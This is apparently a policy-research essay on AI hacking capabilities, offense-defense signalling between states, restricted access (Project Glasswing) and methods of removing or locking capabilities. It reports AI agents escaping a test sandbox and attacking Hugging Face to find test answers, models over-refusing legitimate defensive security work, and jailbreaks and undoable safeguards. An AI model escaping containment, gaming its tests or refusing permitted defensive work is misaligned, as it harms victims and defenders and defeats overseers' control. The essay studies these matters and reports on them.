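| Inputs | Computing power low to medium, data low, algorithms very low | Large data centres, but not what they are for |
| Model capabilities | Falls as models become more general | Test results for public models, but little about withheld ones |
| Use cases | Hardware high, software medium | Weapons and their trials, but few uses of software |
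| Deployment | Rises if armies and civilians use different models | Some contracts and terms of use |

Computing power is the easiest input to observe. Training a leading model takes so much electricity and cooling that satellites and other sensors might detect it. Outsiders can also track the machines that make advanced chips, because only one company, ASML, produces the most advanced kind. But the same chips can model the climate or run military simulations. The data from the final stage of training would reveal more about the developer's purpose, but a rival may never see it.

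*Capabilities* are harder to judge because a general skill has many uses. A model that helps doctors make diagnoses could also help sort casualties on a battlefield. Hickey recommends sharing the results of outside tests to build trust, but outsiders can't test a model that the developer withholds.

The clearest evidence comes from use cases that involve hardware. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile-defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones. Hickey says that in 2009 Vladimir Putin supported placing Aegis in the Black Sea because it would do little against Russian missiles, so the United States could defend against Iran without alarming Russia. A more general AI would weaken this signal, because software that predicts the path of one type of missile might also predict the path of another. The interceptor's limited range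 would still reassure Russia somewhat.

At the level of *deployment*, Hickey compares civilian progress with the military progress that comes from it. If an x per cent improvement in civilian capabilities improves military ones by y per cent, a ratio y/x close to 1 means that the two are hard to separate. Hickey judged the ratio to be low in 2024, when models were too unreliable for much military work. It has almost certainly risen since, especially for hacking.

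A rival can therefore see a large data centre early on, without knowing its purpose, and a weapon much later, when its purpose is obvious. It mostly cannot see the model at the stage in between, when the developer decides what to withhold. However, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of hardware that could check how chips are used, suggests that states may often trust their intelligence services to identify the important military sites. It also acknowledges that some dangerous military uses of AI may have no easily detected site.

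Nuclear inspectors can measure physical quantities, such as the number of missiles at a base. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. Researchers are learning to interpret how models work internally, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

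### Finding a flaw to fix it or use it

Offensive and defensive AI are hardest to tell apart in hacking. To protect a hospital's records system, a security tester reads the code or feeds it strange inputs until something breaks. The tester then checks whether an outsider could reach the flaw, and often writes a working exploit to prove that it is real. A criminal does the same things and differs only in the last step, using the flaw to break in instead of reporting it to the software's maker.

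The same problem exists between governments. As Hickey notes, a state may enter a foreign network for defensive reasons, such as watching a hostile hacking group, and later use the same access to attack. The network's owner cannot know whether it will. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) conclude in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that, with some exceptions, whether AI is offensive or defensive depends on how people develop, deploy and control it rather than on the technology itself.

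Finding flaws and exploiting them are somewhat different skills. Claude Opus 5 found vulnerabilities almost as often as Claude Mythos 5 but turned far fewer of them into working exploits. A developer could perhaps aim for a model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. An attacker could still use that model to find flaws, then write the exploits by hand or with another model. Defenders would lose the exploits they use to prove which flaws matter.

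Developers have tried to separate attackers from defenders request by request, with mixed results. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 real requests from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software.

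The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. Campbell and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword, so part of this gap may come from what the students wanted rather than how they asked for it. Keywords and claims of permission alone predicted refusals little better than chance. A measure of each request's overall meaning predicted them well, which suggests that the models were reacting to how close a request came to harmful material.

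The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, against 11.6% of requests without that claim. When the researchers removed the claims and kept the tasks the same, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers can easily claim to be defenders too, so the claim is weak evidence of defensive intent. AsiaOne reports that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches had tricked models into believing they were doing legitimate defensive work.

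The models in the study date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better way to decide which requests to refuse. A developer would ignore the user's stated intention and weigh what the request contributes to an attack, and how much damage that could do, against its value to defenders and how often legitimate users need it. This is close to Simon's reply to Madariaga, since both rely on which use predominates instead of a perfect line between offense and defense. The framework might make refusals more accurate, but a foreign rival would learn little from the improvement because it cannot see the requests or the decisions.

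### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 these refusals hindered a real defence, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

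To work out what the attackers had done, Hugging Face first tried using leading commercial AI models to read the logs. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Using AI, the company finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Running GLM-5.2 on its own computers also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company.

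On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced and without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The models broke out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose released version has protections against such work. The safeguards on commercial models therefore hindered the victim but not the attacking models, which ran without them.

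Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further and called for all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it stands to gain from this. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told AsiaOne that restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can still get capable models elsewhere. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users, which checks who is asking instead of what they ask, but this solves the problem only for Hugging Face.

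Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool it used to defend itself. Because American developers withheld this capability, the company turned to a foreign competitor for it. That gives the competitor no reason to attack and, if anything, a reason to welcome the restraint.

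The episode is more worrying for relations between states. OpenAI was running a test, but Hugging Face saw a break-in and reported it to the police before it knew whose models were involved. If the target had been a foreign ministry, its government would have had to guess whether the United States was attacking it. An explanation from OpenAI several days later might not have been very convincing.

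### What giving up offence would cost

Suppose a developer keeps a model that finds and exploits flaws but promises to use it only for defence. Take the evenly split rival from the earlier examples, which puts its chance of loss at 0.25 and attacks if that chance is above 0.2. Now it observes that the developer's work looks defensive. A restrained developer always looks this way, and a secret offensive programme manages to look this way with probability r. By Bayes' rule, the rival's trust in the restraint becomes

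1 / (1 + r)

If offence and defence are easy to tell apart, r might be 0.2. The rival's trust then rises from 50% to about 83%, its estimated chance of loss falls to 0.15, and it does not attack. If they are hard to tell apart and r is 0.9, trust rises only to about 53%. The estimated chance of loss is then about 0.24, so the rival attacks, as it would have without the observation. These values are invented, but they show why defensive conduct does not reassure a rival if an offensive programme would look the same.

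A developer could promise to report every flaw it finds, since a flaw stops being a weapon once everyone has fixed it. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest setting rules for behaviour, instead of limiting capabilities, for technologies like AI. But a violation may come to light only after the damage is done. A rival would see the software flaws the developer reports but not any it keeps.

Giving up the whole skill is more convincing, and Jervis considered a close parallel. Missile submarines helped to keep the peace during the Cold War because they could survive a first strike and retaliate. A state could therefore give up research on hunting submarines to show that it had no plans for a first strike. But it would also lose its best way of learning whether its own submarines were safe, and the forces that hunt missile submarines also help to protect merchant ships from other submarines. Jervis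 thought the sacrifice might still be worthwhile for the United States, because it would reassure the Soviet Union, and an attack on merchant ships was unlikely.

AI developers face the same loss of protection. Evo 2's weaker predictions about human viruses hinder vaccine designers as well as people who might design weapons. A developer that gave up finding software flaws would stop finding them for hospitals and power companies too. Jervis's reason for accepting the loss does not apply here, because attacks on computer systems already happen all the time. Whether the loss would be worth it depends partly on whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more.

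## What changes when only chosen defenders get the capability?

A developer can influence that by choosing who gets the AI first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

### What Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers do not know about. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The model read the code for likely flaws, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report with a demonstration of any flaw it confirmed. The researchers ran hundreds of copies, each starting from a different file so that they would not all find the same bug.

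The model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The biggest change was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

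Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model in these skills. Carlini and colleagues say the skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill with exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting it. Another was the lack of adequate safeguards.

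Carlini and colleagues expect models like this to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program odd inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, but they are now an important part of defence. In the short run, though, attackers could gain more if developers release these models carelessly.

### Project Glasswing

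Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to groups working on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

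Anthropic says the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed 62% as serious and another 28% as real but less severe.

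Fixing the flaws has been much slower. Anthropic keeps a public count of the open-source flaws its models have found. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the figures for May, and the November figures come from the current version of the count (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
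| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled. These figures probably understate the number of fixes, since some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it and many reports were recent. But several maintainers, who are often volunteers, said they were overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports to give them more time to write patches. Patches also protect only the people who install them.

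### More searching helps attackers, then defenders

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens to the offence-defence balance when both sides invest more. In its example of a wall along a border, an attacker can walk around half a wall, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much.

They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to have

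A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender doesn't know about. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number is back down to 9. At low levels of effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, which helps the attacker. At high levels the defender has found nearly everything.

This suggests why a developer might give a model to defenders alone. Suppose a new model raises the number of flaws its user can find from 10 to 50. If everyone gets the model, the attacker's usable flaws rise from 9 to 25. If only the defender gets it, they fall to 5. Giving everyone a later model that finds 90 flaws would do less harm, because the attacker would have 9 usable flaws, the same as before either model existed.

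The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but Glasswing's backlog shows that known flaws can stay unpatched. If each side finds 50 flaws but the defender patches only 6 of its 50 (12%, as on Anthropic's dashboard), the attacker has 47 usable flaws rather than 25.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the flaws defenders find. They note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. But this helps only if the defender acts in time. VulnCheck, a security company that reviewed Glasswing's findings, notes that the longer a flaw takes to reach its maintainer, the more likely it is that someone else has already found it.

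### What a head start is worth

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds the timing of release to the problem. In its model, a developer chooses how many weeks the defender has a new AI before the attacker gets it. The developer can also release the AI to both at once or to neither.

The attacker and defender then race to exploit or patch the same flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, after which it can do damage every week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Better AI speeds up the earlier steps but not installation. Shipping a patch also helps the attacker, who may find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

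Each side attempts one step a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on its AI. A step with probability κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly probability at 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping the patch always takes one week. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs an average of about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks to produce a working exploit.

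The same calculation, with their estimates for Opus 4.6 as the older model, gives these averages for a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's shortcut:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to both sides increases the attacker's lead from about a week and a half to three weeks, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead.

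The full model gives a similar result. When both sides move from GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender's losses barely change. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender's losses are 28% lower than if both have Mythos Preview. Withholding the new model from both sides doesn't give the defender this advantage. Because each week of delay also hurts the developer, the best head start for the defender in the main example is 24 weeks, or 12 if there is only one flaw. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation many times with varied estimates of the AI models' skills, and giving the defender some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the models compared.

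The case for giving defenders a head start is stronger than for any particular length. GPT-5.1 produced the success rates by playing five security experts who judged the AI models from test results, and Landolt and colleagues chose the penalty for delay themselves. They also assume that the defender can see the attacker's progress, and that the attacker cannot steal the AI or get a similar one elsewhere during the head start.

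Anthropic could not count on that last assumption for long. On the day it announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small group. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that such leads are temporary because cheaper computing and better algorithms let more developers reach a given level of performance over time. They suggest that leading developers use their lead to build defences, but warn that in fields like biotechnology even a better model may not be enough to stop an attack.

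### The view from a country left out

Landolt and colleagues treat all defenders as one party, so every country in their model has access. *The Glasswing Trilogy* (2026), a self-published series critical of the project, argues that access has followed alliances, since every named partner in Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, apart from India, is a US ally or a Western company. Anthropic's launch announcement named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, so companies from those countries were unlikely to be invited.

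A country left out still benefits when it uses the same software as the partners. Anthropic's dashboard lists flaws in Linux, the encryption library OpenSSL and the office suite LibreOffice, which people use all over the world. If a patch covers the version that a hospital in that country runs, the hospital can install it as easily as an American hospital can. The patch also gives the hospital some protection from the American government, because neither criminals nor intelligence agencies can exploit a flaw once it is patched. If the agencies use the same AI as the partners, they may well find many of the same flaws.

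The protection depends on the finder reporting the flaw rather than keeping it secret, and on the hospital installing the patch quickly. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for software companies to fix known flaws. Attackers can study a patch before the hospital installs it, and Mythos Preview is good at turning known flaws into exploits. A country that installs updates slowly could be in more danger after a patch is released than before.

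Software that only this country uses, such as its tax system or a domestic payment network, gets no such help. In the example with 100 flaws, the country's defenders still find only 10. If the American government searched that software with the new model and found 50, it would have 45 usable flaws, compared with 25 if the country had the model too. On Landolt and colleagues' estimates, the American government would have an exploit after about 7 weeks, while a patch would take 13 weeks. Criminals without the model would be no more dangerous than before. So for its own software, such a country should prefer selective access if it mainly fears criminals and general release if it mainly fears the United States.

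Such a country could not rule out offensive use based on what Anthropic has published. The company said at launch that it had discussed Mythos Preview's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials, and it wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A foreign military planner therefore has to consider what the American government could do with the model. These statements do not show that the government has attacked anyone with it, and a careful developer might brief its government about a dangerous model even if no attack were planned.

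The backlog of unreported flaws makes this worse. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the flaws Anthropic's models had found, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest may be duplicates, and Anthropic attributes the delay to limited capacity. To observers abroad, though, a list of thousands of confirmed, unreported flaws looks much like a stockpile of weapons.

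Allies can't rely on access either. Security Affairs lists NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the Glasswing partners that lost access without notice under the US export-control directive of June 2026. That gives other states a reason to want their own model.

Selective access may not make a rival feel safer, even though it keeps the model away from criminals. It also gives the rival a defensive reason to steal the model, since the rival could use a stolen copy to look for vulnerabilities in software that no partner checks. Anthropic could reduce that motive by offering to search the rival's software, but the rival would then have to show its code to an American company.

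### Defenders without access

Restrictions also leave out honest defenders in friendly countries. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Hugging Face had trouble with refusals during a real attack, which shows what can happen to a defender without those tools.

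*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews arguments that support this complaint: defenders outnumber attackers, and small organisations, which cannot afford the best security staff, could get expert help from AI. A restricted programme gives up much of this advantage. Less capable public models already help defenders. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

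The argument for restricting access is that general release would help attackers before most defenders could benefit. An attacker needs only one way in and does not care if an exploit breaks something, whereas a hospital has to test a patch before installing it. Lohn considers nine arguments that favour attackers and nine that favour defenders, and concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI will help more.

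The reply is convincing as long as patching remains slow. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the speed of writing and testing patches affects the defender's losses more than the speed of finding flaws does. Giving the AI model to more people who only look for flaws would lengthen the queue of unpatched flaws, but giving it to people who write and test patches could shorten it.

Anthropic has since tried to give more defenders the model's findings without direct access to the model. In August it began letting business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model for an exploit. An attacker who uploaded somebody else's code would still learn where its flaws were, so the safety of the arrangement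 depends on how well Anthropic checks who owns the code.

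## Can safety measures be separated from the capabilities they restrain?

Anthropic's scanning service withholds exploits from customers, but the model behind it can still write them. A rival government would worry less if Anthropic had removed that ability from the model, and the government might also want to use the same safety methods on its own models.

*Separability* is whether someone can add, remove or share a safety measure without doing the same to capability. A carmaker can fit a seat belt, or copy a competitor's, without touching the engine. Better brakes are harder to separate from performance, because they let people drive faster.

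### Taking a capability out

The most thorough method is to keep the relevant text out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI model checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

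The filtered models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics than an unfiltered model and did just as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as models given safeguards after their initial training could resist.

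That is a serious obstacle for a criminal but a small one for a company that owns a data centre, because the 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool, and a government with its own weapons scientists could supply plenty of it.

Filtering requires training a new model. *Unlearning* instead tries to make a finished model forget, usually by training it further until it does badly on the unwanted topic. This mostly hides the knowledge. In tests by Deeb and Roger, cited in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back after retraining. Even harmless training on an unrelated task can undo the forgetting. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes research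 that found unlearning about as fragile as training a model to refuse requests.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) offers a partial remedy. A developer makes a model unlearn a capability, then trains a new model to imitate the first. Restoring the capability is much harder in the new model, presumably because the hidden knowledge never appears in the outputs it copies. But the developer has to train a second model, and the experiments in which that model was trained entirely from scratch covered only languages and arithmetic.

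In a newer approach, developers decide in advance where a model will store the dangerous knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of a network for biology. While the model trained on Wikipedia, articles labelled as biology could change only that part, which the researchers afterwards set to zero. Reteaching the model biology then took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Strict filtering, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, did no better than this method. Reserving part of the network slowed training on everything else by 6%.

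Reserving part of the network also handles bad labels better than filtering does. Filters make many mistakes. Shilov and colleagues note that one biology classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. With a reserved part, what the model learns from unlabelled biology tends to be stored there too, and is removed with the rest.

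*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules in one model. The main test had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language. A developer can switch on any combination of modules, so it can serve different types of users from one training run instead of training a separate filtered model for each.

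With a module turned off, the model did about as badly on the module's subject as a model never trained on the data. This held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as the models grew. The modules worked especially well when half the training data had no labels. In that case, the model performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a model trained on filtered data performed like one 85% of the way through.

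Roland and colleagues tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens. They expect an attacker with far more data or computing power to recover some of the capability, even from a filtered model. They have not tried the method on a model as large as the leading commercial ones, and they warn that developers may not want the extra complexity. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), methods like these also require training from scratch, so they cannot help with a finished model in which the knowledge has already spread.

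### Knowledge is easier to remove than skill

These experiments mostly removed knowledge. Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicted text, such as research papers on cybersecurity. A model that predicts those papers poorly could still be good at breaking into computers.

General improvements can also produce a skill that nobody deliberately trained, as Anthropic says happened with Mythos Preview's hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a similar case in biology. Without explicit training for the task, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. A skill that comes from general reasoning is not contained in any particular set of documents, and removing it would probably make the model worse at programming or biology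 too.

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts Anthropic's account of the hacking skills and suspects they came from serious, deliberate use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. If so, a developer could avoid much of the skill by skipping that stage of training.

Results from Claude Opus 5 partly support both sides. It succeeded at finding flaws without deliberate cyber training, which fits Anthropic's account, but it was weak at writing exploits, which suggests that this part of the skill may well need such training. Claude Opus 4.7 is less informative. Anthropic tried to reduce its cyber skills but also describes it as less capable in general than Mythos Preview, so its weaker hacking is poor evidence that the attempt worked.

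A developer can therefore probably remove most specialised knowledge, such as the details of a laboratory method, with modest drawbacks, but it probably cannot remove the ability to find software flaws from a model that it wants to excel at writing software. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a harmful capability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

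### Locking a capability in place

If a developer can't remove a capability, it can still use filters to block access to it, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The filters can vary by user. Project Glasswing partners use the model without the cybersecurity filter, and Anthropic planned to let selected biologists use it without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filter.

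The safeguards seem fairly strong against the public. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model respond as if it had no safeguards, and they found none in over 1,000 hours, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

The American government was less confident. Semafor reports that the government received a warning about a jailbreak of Fable 5 before it restricted both models in June. A person familiar with the matter also told Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it. If Washington doubted the safeguards even though it could question the company directly, a foreign government has even less reason to trust them.

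Even a safeguard that no user could bypass would not restrain the developer. Anthropic runs Fable 5's filters and can turn them off, as it already does for its partners. The developer also builds safeguards into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo those refusals quickly and cheaply.

From a rival government's perspective, a capability restrained by a removable safety measure could become available very quickly, because the developer's own government could ask or order the company to remove the measure.

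A short breakout time leaves the rival little chance of a warning. Suppose the rival gets one reliable look at the developer's models every 30 days, and a breakout that takes T days (up to 30) starts at a random moment. The chance that a look falls within the breakout is

T / 30

In the earlier example, waiting was as good as attacking when the chance of timely warning was 25%, which here corresponds to a breakout time of 7.5 days. If switching off a filter takes an hour, the chance of warning is about 0.1%, so the rival attacks. If reteaching an unlearned model takes two days, the chance is still only about 7%. The rival would always get warning of a two-month training run. These times are guesses, but an hour and two months are so far apart that the exact values hardly matter.

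With removable modules, a developer can withhold a capability from users and still be able to restore it. Roland and colleagues found that turning a module back up restored its capability to the normal level and left the rest of the model unchanged. A developer that publishes a model without its cybersecurity module removes the capability for everyone who downloads it. But if the developer keeps a copy of the module, it can restore the capability whenever it likes, and a rival government has almost as much to fear as before. Data filtering is harder to reverse because the developer would have to retrain the model, but it may still have the documents it left out.

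Patell and Guest describe *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that make it difficult or impossible for a state to carry out a threat later. Locking a module does not meet this definition. Destroying the module and every copy would come closer, but the developer would then have to prove that no copy survived.

### Safety as defence, capability as offence

Even a locked model might give a rival some comfort if the rival could see that the developer was putting most of its effort into safety. Alex Ray's *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* adapts Jervis's four worlds to this question. It replaces offence with capabilities, meaning the power to take strategically important actions with AI, and defence with safety, meaning that the AI systems people control and use do not threaten a catastrophe.

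The danger depends on whether investing mainly in capabilities or mainly in safety gives an organisation a strategic advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell which it is doing. If capabilities bring the advantage and outsiders can't tell, the world is dangerous on both counts, and Ray thinks this is the world we live in. If outsiders could tell, they would have warning that an organisation was pursuing capabilities and a chance to negotiate with it.

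The situation is better if safety brings the advantage. Peace is then possible even when outsiders can't see who is investing in safety, though some tension remains. When they can see, the world becomes doubly stable. Ray finds a real safety advantage hard to imagine, because an organisation could attract staff, partners and public support merely by appearing safe.

Ray offers the comparison tentatively and thinks it fits badly in places. One difference that is especially important for a rival is that a fort protects only the country that builds it, while a company that stops its AI agents from escaping a test also protects any foreign ministry they might have attacked. A rival therefore has a reason to want the developer to be good at safety. But this kind of safety does not stop an enemy from attacking, so a country that gave up AI capabilities would still need some other defence.

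Outsiders struggle to tell safety work from capabilities work partly because the experiments look similar. To test whether a filter works, a safety team has to know what the model can do without it. Roland and colleagues had to train a working cybersecurity module before they could show that switching it off removed the capability. A foreign intelligence service that learned only about the training would probably mistake the project for capabilities work.

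### What rivals could share

Sharing safety research would show a rival some of this work directly, but it might also pass on capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) discusses how cooperation might advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or let one side do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

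Bucknall and colleagues think research on *verification*, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems, is among the easier kinds to share. Proving how much computing power a company used doesn't teach anyone how to build a better model. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its hardware and security, and one side could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Protocols, such as a common procedure for reporting accidents, are also fairly easy to share because they mostly consist of what both sides already know.

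Shared computers and software are riskier because people can use them for other purposes. Sharing tests of dangerous capabilities can also help a rival improve its models. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their techniques may improve it in ordinary use too. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which is useful in testing and also made models better at many tasks. A rival can also use a good test of a dangerous capability as a training target. Tests for false or biased answers carry less risk.

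American and Chinese researchers already cooperate on AI safety. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers, although most American safety research still has no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated far less.

The ratings are expert judgements unsupported by measurements. They suggest that the areas that are easiest to share do the least to make a model safe; a reporting procedure, for example, does not remove a skill from the model.

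Methods for removing capabilities are not among the four areas, but they seem fairly easy to share by the same standards. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and models, which mainly help other developers build a model that knows less. However, a filter that finds dangerous documents to discard them could also be used to collect them.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

In the early 1960s the United States had to decide whether to help the Soviet Union control its nuclear weapons by sharing *permissive action links*, which prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. The case against sharing them was that explaining the lock might reveal something about the American weapon and would give the Soviet Union better control of weapons aimed at the United States. The case for sharing was that an unauthorised Soviet launch would be a disaster for Americans too.

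The United States shared the basic designs, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who cite research by Jeffrey Ding. Both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A lock built deep into a warhead would presumably have been harder to share.

Fable 5's filters resemble the simpler kind of lock. They are separate from the model, so Anthropic could explain to a Chinese developer how they work without handing over the model. It would probably want to keep some details secret, especially which tricks still get past the filters.

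The precedent also shows that a lock does little to reassure a rival about deliberate attack. A permissive action link could stop a rogue officer but not a president, so the Soviet Union still had to fear an authorised American strike. Similarly, Fable 5's filters can stop a criminal, but not Anthropic or a government it cooperates with.

### Does better control make a better weapon?

An army can store a locked weapon in more places and closer to the front because a thief could not use it. Critics of safety research can similarly argue that making an AI model reliably do what its owner wants makes it both safer for the owner and more useful against an enemy.

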